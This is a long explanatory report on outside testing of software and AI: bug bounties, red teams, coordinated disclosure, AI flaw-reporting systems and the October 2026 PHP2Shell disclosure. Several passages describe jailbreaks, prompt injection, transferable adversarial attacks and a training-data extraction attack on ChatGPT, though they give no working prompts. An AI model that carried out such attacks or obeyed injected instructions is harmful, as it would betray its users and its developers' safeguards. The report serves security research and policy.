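# How software and AI systems are opened to outside testers, and what each method reveals

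## What it means to open a system to outside testers

Outside testing means letting people who do not work for a system's developer look for weaknesses in it. A weakness is anything that lets someone misuse the system or makes it go wrong. The tester can be a hobbyist, a university group, a hired firm or an AI tool that someone else runs. Google has paid outsiders for reports since 2010, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now run similar programs for their models.

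A developer can open a system to outside testers in several ways. It can publish an address where anyone can send reports. It can run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid weakness they report. It can hire a firm for a penetration test, a time-limited attempt to find and exploit weaknesses within agreed limits. It can bring in a red team, whose members act as an adversary pursuing a goal. (In AI, people also use "red team" for anyone who tries to make a model misbehave.) It can hold a public attack contest. It can publish its source code or, for an AI model, the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. It can also set up a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, and record what real attackers do to it.

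### Why developers look outside

The plainest reason to open a system to outside testers is that few developers could employ as many people themselves. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit in 2024 for at least one vulnerability, meaning a weakness in software that an attacker can use to break a security rule. Outsiders also use a system in ways its makers never planned for, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these unplanned uses are where developers of general-purpose AI are least able to find the critical flaws themselves.

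People who build a system together tend to share the assumptions that led to its mistakes. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the red team back to Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and describe how the US military set up formal red teams after the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly to counter groupthink. They add that most employees who red-team AI models have little training in linguistics, law, history or ethics, and that most testing happens in English. Outside testers help with this only if their backgrounds differ from the staff's, since English-speaking security engineers will probably miss much of what other English-speaking security engineers missed.

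A developer also has an interest in good news about the system it tests, because it sells that system, and it decides which numbers to publish. In April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities with little human help. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company's report on the results withheld the details and in effect asked readers to trust it. Anthropic (2026) answers part of that complaint with a public dashboard. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company posts a hash, a short fingerprint of the details that readers can check them against once they are published. This guards against later changes to a finding, but readers still can't check whether the unpublished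 findings are real.

How much outsiders add depends on what the insiders already have. Outside researchers got no access to Mythos Preview, and Mosk studied what they did next. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer vulnerabilities there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, but they had moved to where the competition was weaker. That could mean few weaknesses remained in the Glasswing firms' code, or only that searching there was no longer worth the effort.

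Opening a system to outside testers doesn't end the shortage of staff, because much of the work moves from finding weaknesses to reading reports. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months of 2026, all with some AI involvement. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts that the reports are mostly accurate but the key maintainers still feel overloaded. Anthropic, which sends reports to maintainers, says human review is the step that limits how many findings it can pass on.

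### Six choices behind every method

A developer who opens a system to outside testers decides who may take part, what they can see, what they may do, what they gain, when the testing ends, and who learns the result. The developer makes these choices even if no one writes them down.

*Who may come* largely determines how independent the testing is. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* describes a range from in-house testing (first-party), through contracted testing (second-party), to testing by people who have no contract with the developer (third-party). Contracted testers usually get better access, but they work for the developer whose product they are judging. Independent testers have no obligation to the developer, but often get only the access any customer has. Some arrangements fall between these categories, such as bug bounties, where hunters have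 no employer but work under the developer's rules and depend on the developer for payment.

*What they can see* ranges from black-box access, where testers see only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, where they also have the source code or the model weights. Developers can also choose something in between. Meta (2025), for example, built a tool that makes it easier to study how WhatsApp communicates over the network and gave it to some of its long-time bounty researchers without sharing the source code. Programmers write source code for people to read, so a tester who finds a mistake in it can usually see why it is a mistake, but a tester can learn very little from reading a model's weights. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists this opacity among the properties that distinguish AI from ordinary software.

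A testing program's scope is the list of systems and kinds of weakness that testers may examine and report. It can be narrower than an outsider would expect. For example, Google defines four categories of attack on AI prompts, but according to Longpre and colleagues its reward program accepts only three. Testers also need some assurance that the developer won't sue them, because ordinary terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. This assurance can come from a safe harbor, which is the developer's promise not to take legal action against testers who follow stated rules in good faith.

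Outside testers may gain money, a prize, public credit, a publication or nothing. A penetration tester earns the same fee even after finding little. A bounty hunter usually earns nothing for a weakness that someone else has already reported, even after weeks of work, so bounty hunters have good reason to prefer new programs and easy targets.

When outside access ends matters most for published code or weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Access through a contract or contest ends when the contract or contest does.

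Outsiders and developers are most likely to disagree about *who learns the result*. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and the public later, after a fix or a deadline. Even then, the flaw may be in another company's software, and that company needs the report. For example, a researcher reported to Meta that malicious applications could run their own code on its Quest headsets. Meta traced the cause to software from Unity, which then fixed it for everyone who had built on that software.

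The table shows the usual form of each method. Real programs combine them, and a developer may well publish its source code and also pay bounties for bugs found in it.

| Method | Outsider's adversarial role | Who may come | What they can see | What they may do | What they gain | When it ends | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open reporting channel | Reporter | Anyone | Usually black-box | Look within the scope and report | Credit, at most | No set end | Developer first, public later |
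| Bug bounty | Bounty hunter | Anyone, or invited testers | Usually black-box | Test within the scope | Money for each new valid report | When the developer withdraws the offer | Developer; public if the rules allow |
| Penetration test | Hired attacker | A contracted firm | Whatever the contract grants | Break in within the scope | A fee, whatever turns up | On an agreed date | The client |
| Red team or outside evaluation | Adversary with a goal | Chosen specialists | Anything from black-box to white-box | Pursue the goal under agreed rules | A fee, or access and a publication | On an agreed date, often before a release | Developer; sometimes the public |
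| Public attack contest | Contestant | Anyone who registers | Usually black-box | Attack set targets | Prizes and rank | On the closing date | Organiser, then often the public |
| Published source code | Reader of the code | Anyone | White-box | Read, run and change the code | Use of the software, credit | Never | The finder, who may tell no one |
| Published weights | Holder of the weights | Anyone | White-box | Run, alter and retrain the model | Use of the model, research results | Never | The finder, who may tell no one |
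| Honeypot | Unwitting attacker | Whoever stumbles on it | What a real system would show | Whatever the decoy permits | Nothing, though they expect something | When the operator switches it off | The operator |

A honeypot differs from the other methods in that the visitor doesn't know a test is going on. The operator learns mostly about attackers, and only indirectly about the real system's weaknesses.

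### What a count of findings counts

The number of weaknesses that developers say a method revealed depends heavily on when they count. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports. (The figures here are invented, and real proportions vary a great deal.) The developer's staff triage the reports, which means sorting them by validity, novelty, scope and severity. They reject 55 because the tester misread the code, the product works as intended, or the problem is out of scope. Of the 45 valid reports, 15 repeat a weakness described in another report, which leaves 30 distinct weaknesses. The staff rate six of these as severe.

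The last step requires a forecast of which weaknesses attackers will use. If a forecasting model gives two of the six weaknesses a 40 percent chance each and the other four a 5 percent chance each, the chances add up to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the developer should expect attackers to exploit about one of them. The developer could therefore defend reporting the batch as 100 findings, 45, 30, six, or one.

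The middle number in this sequence also depends on when the developer removes duplicates. The case study *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which covers the Chromium and Firefox browsers, counts a duplicate as valid only if the original report is valid. Suppose 20 of the 55 rejected reports were also duplicates. Then 35 of the 100 reports were duplicates, which is within the 30 to 40 percent range that *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) gives for bug bounties. A developer that removes duplicates first gets 100, 65 and 30, while one that removes invalid reports first gets 100, 45 and 30. Duplicates earn testers little, but they record rediscovery, which is when someone independently finds a weakness that another person has already found. Rediscovery is useful evidence about how many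 weaknesses are left.

The word "valid" also has no fixed meaning. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) reproduces Google's labels, which include "won't fix" for reports that the security team decides not to track as a separate security bug, often because the product works as intended. Anthropic counts some "won't fix" findings as true positives, reasoning that the bug is real even if the maintainer is unlikely to address it. It also counts real bugs that someone had already reported.

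With that in mind, here is Anthropic's own funnel for open-source software as of November 2, 2026:

- Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities.
- Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent.
- Maintainers had received 5,087 reports. For 3,225 of these Anthropic had skipped the outside review.
- Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629.

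The 94.2 percent covers only the roughly one-sixth of candidates that a firm had reviewed, and applying it to all 37,966 would require knowing how the firms' share was chosen. The patched count lags because fixes take time, so it reflects how busy maintainers are as much as the quality of the findings.

In November 2026, the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code, and curl's maintainers sorted the claims themselves. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that they confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the matter backwards. So 41 of the 45 findings, or 91 percent, pointed to a real problem, and 11 percent were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. The overloaded maintainers had also just raised the bar for a "low" severity vulnerability, so even curl's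 own rates before and after that change are not quite comparable.

Headline figures from different programs are even harder to compare. Meta reports around 13,000 submissions in 2025, almost 800 of them valid (about 6 percent), and over $4 million in payments. Google's headline figure is the amount it paid, over $17 million for the same year. Google may pay more for each weakness, have more products in scope, or get more severe reports, so its larger total doesn't show that its outside testers found four times as much.

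In almost every setting, attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of reported vulnerabilities. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study that observed exploitation of only 5 percent of known vulnerabilities. In December 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities held 1,228 entries, or 0.5 percent of the roughly 260,000 in the main public catalogue, but the list covers only systems that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure. Companies that can't fix everything often rely on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will observe an exploit in the next 30 days. It ignores past exploitation by design, so its scores are too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. For Project Glasswing, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company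 VulnCheck, reports more than 23,000 findings, 126 published catalogue entries and one vulnerability exploited in the wild.

The figure of one in 23,000 does not measure the value of the other findings, because a weakness that a developer fixes before any attacker finds it never reaches the last stage, which is the intended outcome. The share of vulnerabilities exploited is not a safe substitute for the number exploited. Mosk estimates that the share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change. The share fell because the firms were disclosing many more vulnerabilities.

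### How an AI flaw differs from a software vulnerability

An Anthropic researcher used the same scanner to find a weakness in curl, reported separately from the 45, that is a good example of the ordinary kind. During certain uploads, the program kept using memory it had already released. A malicious server could in principle have used this to run its own code on the user's machine, though a crash was much more likely, and the maintainers rated the weakness "high". The report included a setup that reproduced the fault, and the maintainers changed the specific part of the code where it occurred.

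People tend to call problems with AI models "flaws", which Longpre and colleagues define broadly as conditions or behaviour that allow someone or something to violate a safety, security or other policy. A flaw need not involve an attacker, but two kinds that come up often in this report do. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer questions it is meant to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such questions. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, that diverts the system from its user's task. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection.

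Developers can seldom repair such flaws in one place, and the flaws may not appear every time. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that studies often count successful goals instead, and give the attacker many tries at each. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1 percent and K = 392, the number of tries in one well-known study, this probability is 98 percent.

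Chu and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, a chat model whose weights Meta has published, and measured a success rate of 31 percent on a single try without a jailbreak. To test how much the method of measurement matters, Chouldechova and colleagues later put the same requests to the model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and counted a request as successful if any of the 50 answers complied. The success rate rose to 83 percent, still without a jailbreak. Some of the requests were not harmful in the first place. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities clearly did so.

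Someone or something also has to decide whether an answer counts as a success, and that judge makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of true successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Even if attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, a judge's errors can make one model look much less safe than the other. If the judge catches 76 percent of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failed ones, the measured success rate is 46 percent. If it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent on the second, the measured rate is 60 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both models. The disagreement between curl and Anthropic over what is "valid" is the software counterpart of this problem.

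Repair is also less certain, because a developer can retrain a model to refuse one request and find that the flaw survives in another wording. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how removed behaviour can persist under paraphrase or after later training, and how narrow updates can change what a model refuses in unrelated areas. New versions don't reliably do better than old ones, so a test result applies mainly to the version tested. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios; the violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attack success rose between generations for the GPT and Claude families and fell for Pixtral and Qwen. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026),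 Claude Fable 5 resisted an automated attacker much better than Opus 4.8 had, but the small update to Fable 5.1 lost most of that improvement.

Software differs from AI only in degree, though. Sinha and colleagues stress that many AI flaws have no known fix, but they point out that some software flaws don't either. Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, has no general repair, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Ordinary patches can also be incomplete. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), AI models repaired vulnerable software, and in 92 of 524 test intervals another exploit succeeded after the first had stopped working.

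Most companies' rules do not yet account for even this difference of degree. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 82 percent of AI vendors had no disclosure policy specific to AI, and raises the question of how a data scientist who receives such a report could "patch" a model at all. Longpre and Appel want reports of AI flaws to state how often the bad output appears, which a report on curl would rarely need to do. Developers also have no settled way to tell when two reports describe the same flaw. If a hundred testers get the same forbidden answer with a hundred different wordings, a developer could log one flaw and 99 duplicates, or a hundred flaws. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating the unpatchable weakness as a class and each attack as a separate entry under it, as software catalogues already do. Until developers agree on a similar convention, a count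 of AI flaws will also depend on how each developer groups attacks, which a count of software vulnerabilities does not.

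## Vulnerability disclosure and AI flaw reporting

The simplest way to open a system to outside testers is to publish an address where anyone can report a weakness, and read the reports that arrive. The developer doesn't pay or choose the testers, so the rules for handling reports matter a lot, especially those on how long a weakness stays secret and whether its finder risks a lawsuit.

### The path of one report

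PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. About 70 percent of websites whose server-side language is known use it, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). A small team of volunteers and paid developers handles its security reports. Daubois, a member of the team, describes its work in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026).

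A tester who finds an input that crashes PHP reduces it to the smallest script that triggers the crash, then sends the script through a private form on GitHub, the site that hosts PHP's code. Posting it in the public bug list would reveal the flaw to attackers before a fix exists. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to reply quickly, even if only to confirm that the report has arrived. GitHub's form has no field for a publication date, so the tester and the maintainers have to agree on one themselves.

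A member of the team then tries to reproduce the crash. If it appears only on one unusual build, it is weak evidence of a problem in the PHP that people run. The team also checks the report against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. If a programmer passes unchecked user input to a database, for example, that counts as the programmer's mistake, not PHP's. Severity depends mainly on which input an attacker controls and what the attacker gains from it. Daubois says reporters gloss over this part more than any other.

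If the report proves valid, someone writes a patch. The team gives the vulnerability a CVE ID, which is its number in the main public catalogue, and publishes an advisory when the patch is ready. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities. It closed 106 other reports that were invalid, repeated an earlier one or couldn't be reproduced, and it still had a backlog. Reports take much less effort to write with AI tools, so the team now gets far more of them.

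### Secrecy, publication and deadlines

A finder who reports a flaw privately and never publishes it reveals nothing to attackers, but gives the developer little reason to hurry. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details immediately. This lets users switch off the affected feature and pushes the developer to act quickly, but attackers get the details before a fix is available. Most of the industry has settled on coordinated disclosure, though people who accept it still disagree about how long the finder should wait before publishing.

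The right length for a disclosure deadline depends partly on how likely attackers are to find the same weakness before it expires. If they have a constant chance r of finding it each day, the chance that they find it within t days is 1 − e^(−rt). With an invented rate of 0.2 percent a day, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk from 16 percent to 6 percent. With an invented rate of 1 percent a day, the same cut lowers it from 59 percent to 26 percent. A short deadline therefore reduces the risk much more when rediscovery is fast, and AI tools that let many people search the same code presumably make it faster. However, a short deadline may lead the developer to ship a bad patch or none.

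The best-known deadline is set by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software. It gives developers 90 days to fix a vulnerability. Under rules adopted in 2021, if the developer meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90, unless the developer can finish the fix within a 14-day grace period. The deadline is seven days for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using.

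In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing early notices on a trial basis. About a week after reporting a vulnerability, it publishes the names of the developer and the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The notice is mainly for companies that build the affected software into their own products, because a fix in the original code doesn't protect their customers until those companies ship it.

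Developers mostly meet the deadline. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 reports that Project Zero made under its 90-day rule from 2019 to 2021, of which developers had fixed 351. Fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These figures have no comparison group, though, and the companies, which are mostly large, might have sped up anyway.

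### What publication does to patches and attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly developers patched vulnerabilities before and after they became public. They combined records from CERT/CC, a US body that passes reports from finders to developers, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. Their statistical model estimated the chance that a developer would release a patch on any given day while a vulnerability was still unpatched. Publication made that chance nearly two and a half times as high. For instance, if the chance were 1 percent a day while the vulnerability was secret, it would be about 2.5 percent once it was public, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40.

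The data are observational and date from the early 2000s. Finders may have published early because a developer was ignoring them, in which case the true effect is larger than the estimate. Still, developers have a clear motive to respond. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that software companies' stock prices fell by an average of about 0.6 percent around the announcement of a vulnerability, and by more if no patch was available.

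In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used attacks recorded on honeypots to compare vulnerabilities that were secret, public but unpatched, and patched. On average, the patched ones attracted the most attacks. After the researchers accounted for the passage of time, patching a public vulnerability reduced attacks, while patching a secret one caused a spike that then faded. The spike probably occurred because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

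Any fix to widely used software gives attackers information about the flaw, which puts users who are slow to install the fix at risk. This risk is also the argument for Project Zero's policy of withholding details for an extra 30 days, although the delay only slows down attackers who can't work out the details from the patch.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this trade-off mathematically. A planner sets the length of the secret period, and the developer then decides when to release a patch. Because the developer bears only part of the losses that attacks cause its customers, it typically patches later than would be best for everyone, and the planner should respond by shortening the secret period. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. The argument for a shorter period assumes that the developer could work faster if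 it wanted to, which is reasonable for a large company but doubtful for a few volunteers.

### The finder's legal risk

Testers who try to get around a model's safeguards often break the developer's terms of service and can lose their accounts, which may end a researcher's access to the model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked developers to promise both the usual safe harbor against legal action and a "technical" safe harbor against account suspension.

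In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets companies sue. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a tester must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make such systems safer. The policy removed the most serious threat for many testers, federal prosecution, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. Because the policy is about security research, someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers or dangerous medical advice can't be sure that it applies.

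HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programs for other organisations, published a safe harbor for AI research in 2026 to address this last problem. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized, to take no legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that conflict with such testing. The promise covers only systems the organisation controls, so a tester who wants to check a flaw that affects five developers needs a separate promise from each.

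Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. An outsider's report of a vulnerability that no attacker has used doesn't trigger these duties, and the requirement to have a coordinated disclosure policy doesn't apply until December 2027. The act covers products, so a chatbot available only as an online service probably falls outside it.

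In a 2023 open letter about the draft law, a group of security experts objected that the 24-hour rule would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched vulnerabilities, which intelligence services could misuse and thieves could steal. The final law only partly meets this objection, by letting the authority that receives a warning withhold it on security grounds.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

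AI researchers have borrowed the 90-day convention. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that an odd request could make ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on August 30 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later.

Two years on, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, found that AI still lacked most of what makes this routine in software. They made three proposals:

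- Testers would file standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers would run disclosure programs with a broad scope and a safe harbor.
- A shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerns.

The third proposal matters for AI because one flaw often affects many developers. Companies train their models in similar ways on similar data, so an attack on one model may work on another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed this with jailbreaks developed on open-weight models and then tried on commercial chatbots. The jailbreaks succeeded in about two thirds of cases on Google's PaLM 2 but in only about 2 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2, so someone who finds such a flaw can't know which developers are affected without testing every developer's models.

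A single model also reaches users through many products. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface, and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. A flaw may be in the model or in the way one of these products uses it, and the person who finds it usually can't tell which.

For their flaw reporting system FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 places to report an AI flaw or incident, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Their forms have between seven and 53 fields. To fix a flaw, developers need to know which version of the model the user had and how they accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had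 reporting channels.

Reporters experience less coordination than the figure of eight out of 12 implies. Longpre and colleagues also found that recipients don't share reports with other groups by default, so a person who finds a widespread flaw has to report it to each company separately. Both findings are probably true, since a policy can allow coordination that seldom happens. FLARE-AI lets a reporter fill in one form and send the resulting report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. For reporters who would rather handle it themselves, it can also produce the report without storing or sending anything.

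Some flaws are legally risky to document. If a model produces sexual images of children, a tester who saves them, even if only as evidence, may be committing a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives people who report flaws any guidance on this.

Even a perfect form is of little use if the developer doesn't want the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 of them, or 36 percent, had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The 48 companies whose policies mention AI vulnerabilities welcome some kinds much more than others:

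| Kind of weakness | How often in scope |
|---|---|
| Breach of an ordinary security goal | 91% |
| Copying a model by querying it | 90% |
| Inputs altered to fool a model | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 27% |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 17% |

Developers accept reports of the weaknesses that look most like software vulnerabilities, for a practical reason. A security team knows how to handle a data leak, but it could receive an endless stream of jailbreaks and false answers without being able to fix any of them permanently, and each report would take time away from the leaks. But most of the harm seems to lie elsewhere. The researchers examined 320 public incidents involving these vendors, and most concerned what the models said or produced. Some developers, including Google, direct content problems to a separate channel, but the person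 reporting a problem has to know that, and a company with no such channel doesn't hear about these problems.

The disclosure deadline also works less well for AI flaws. With software, the 90 days give the developer time to write a patch. When an AI flaw has no reliable fix, the developer can use the time to add a filter or train the model to refuse one version of the attack, but the finder must still decide whether to publish an attack that partly works. Publication might push the developer to do more, or it might only help attackers. The studies of patching from the early 2000s can't settle this because they measured the time to a patch.

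### PHP2Shell, October 2026

In October 2026, a coordinated disclosure by the PHP project failed two days before the planned release. It covered two vulnerabilities that the press called PHP2Shell. Each could let an attacker with no account run code on a web server.

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external audit in years. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed that if a request ran out of memory at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), someone thought of a possible attack at the time, but nobody found a concrete way to carry it out. The security team drew up several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many third-party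 extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources. No outsider had reported the problem. A report with a deadline might have forced a choice, but it might not have had much influence without a working attack.

That changed on August 11, 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, reported a working way to run code through the same memory problem. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further routes of attack two weeks later. No outsider had reported the problem in two years, and then three did within two weeks, so it seems unlikely that it would have stayed secret much longer. The Foundation describes OpenAI's finding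 as independent of Calif's. The two may still have used similar tools, in which case the coincidence is weaker evidence of how soon an attacker would have found the problem.

Fixing the problem became the Foundation's top priority, and it planned to release the patches on October 22. That was day 72, well inside the 90 days that Project Zero would have allowed. Then the people who knew the secret began to let it out:

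- At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the CVE IDs of the two vulnerabilities began to spread online. Poireault traces them to a post on the forum Hacker News. The post overstated the severity and gave no technical details. The Foundation moved the release forward by a day, but no further, because distributors were still packaging the fix for their users.
- About five hours later, Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure*. Calif deleted it, but copies were already circulating.
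- Early on October 21, according to the Foundation, the software distributor Chainguard released the fix to its own users ahead of everyone else. Attackers could now study it. Chainguard didn't answer questions from Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

The official patches came out later that day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline before or soon after the release. The patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. On October 22 the company Censys counted more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed release.

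The security firm OffSeq's decoy servers received their first suspicious request on the evening of October 20, about two hours after Calif's video, according to *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, which fits the spike that Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found. But the leak, the video and the patches all came within about a day, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the attacks.

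Amazon later reported attempted attacks going back to October 17, three days before the leak. If Amazon identified them correctly, someone outside the group told about the flaw already knew of it, either from an earlier leak or from their own research. In that case, keeping the flaw secret for longer would have helped that attacker more than anyone else.

Dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that no attempt to exploit the PHP vulnerabilities had worked as of October 23, and that most of the attack code in circulation ran only under laboratory conditions. On October 28, the monitoring company GreyNoise (2026, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*) recorded the first two successful attacks it had seen, both against its own decoys, out of about 209,000 attempts. The same day, Corvin (2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*) reported that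 hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell to compromise 24 firewalls and break into a network linked to the US government. Although the disclosure went badly wrong, most users still had about a week to patch, mainly because the vulnerabilities were hard to exploit. They might not have that long if a future vulnerability is easier to exploit.

The case also raises a problem for the plan to send AI flaw reports to everyone they concern. The video came from one of the finders, and the early release came from a distributor that had good reasons to have the patch in advance. Each additional recipient can protect its own users sooner but could also leak the flaw. A central coordinator could at least decide who needs the full details and who needs only a date.

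### What people report and what they miss

The PHP2Shell vulnerabilities affected every version of PHP back to 5.4, released in 2012. PHP is among the most widely used software in the world, and for most of that time anyone could have reported them. Paid auditing uncovered the first signs of the vulnerabilities and, two years later, produced the working attack. One case can't show that open reporting misses deep problems in general, but it suggests that people who report for little or no reward seldom spend weeks on a difficult part of the code without a particular reason to suspect it.

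Outside testers look much harder at software once its flaws are in the news. Two days after the PHP2Shell patches, details of a third vulnerability that lets attackers run code became public. The PHP Foundation left it for a routine release because an attack would need an unlikely combination of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). PHP had no fix ready until November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On November 19 it patched seven critical vulnerabilities, including an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). A developer who sees a burst of reports like this can't easily tell whether the code has become worse or more people are reading it.

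Open reporting works well for weaknesses that one person can come across, reproduce and send to an obvious owner. It works much less well when a weakness shows up only across many conversations or belongs to several companies. It also depends on the finder recognising that a weakness should be reported. Many AI researchers never find the right form and post their jailbreaks on social media, which amounts to full disclosure even if they didn't intend it.

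## Bug bounties

Developers use bug bounties to draw outsiders to harder problems than unpaid reporters usually take on. They set a reward for each kind of weakness and pay the first person to report a valid one. They pay nothing for a failed search, so bounty hunters carry most of the risk and consider it when choosing targets.

### How a program decides what to pay

Most bounty programs publish a reward table. In the table that Google used for its main program until July 2024, a bug that let an attacker run code on Google's servers earned up to $31,337. A bug that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser earned up to $7,500 if the affected application could let the attacker take over someone's Google account, but only $100 on a low-priority site. Google's reviewers set the final amount. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, they consider how easily an attacker could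 use the bug and how good the report is.

The rules also set the scope. Google's main program covers nearly everything on google.com, youtube.com and several other domains, and separate programs cover Chrome, Android, its cloud services and its open-source code.

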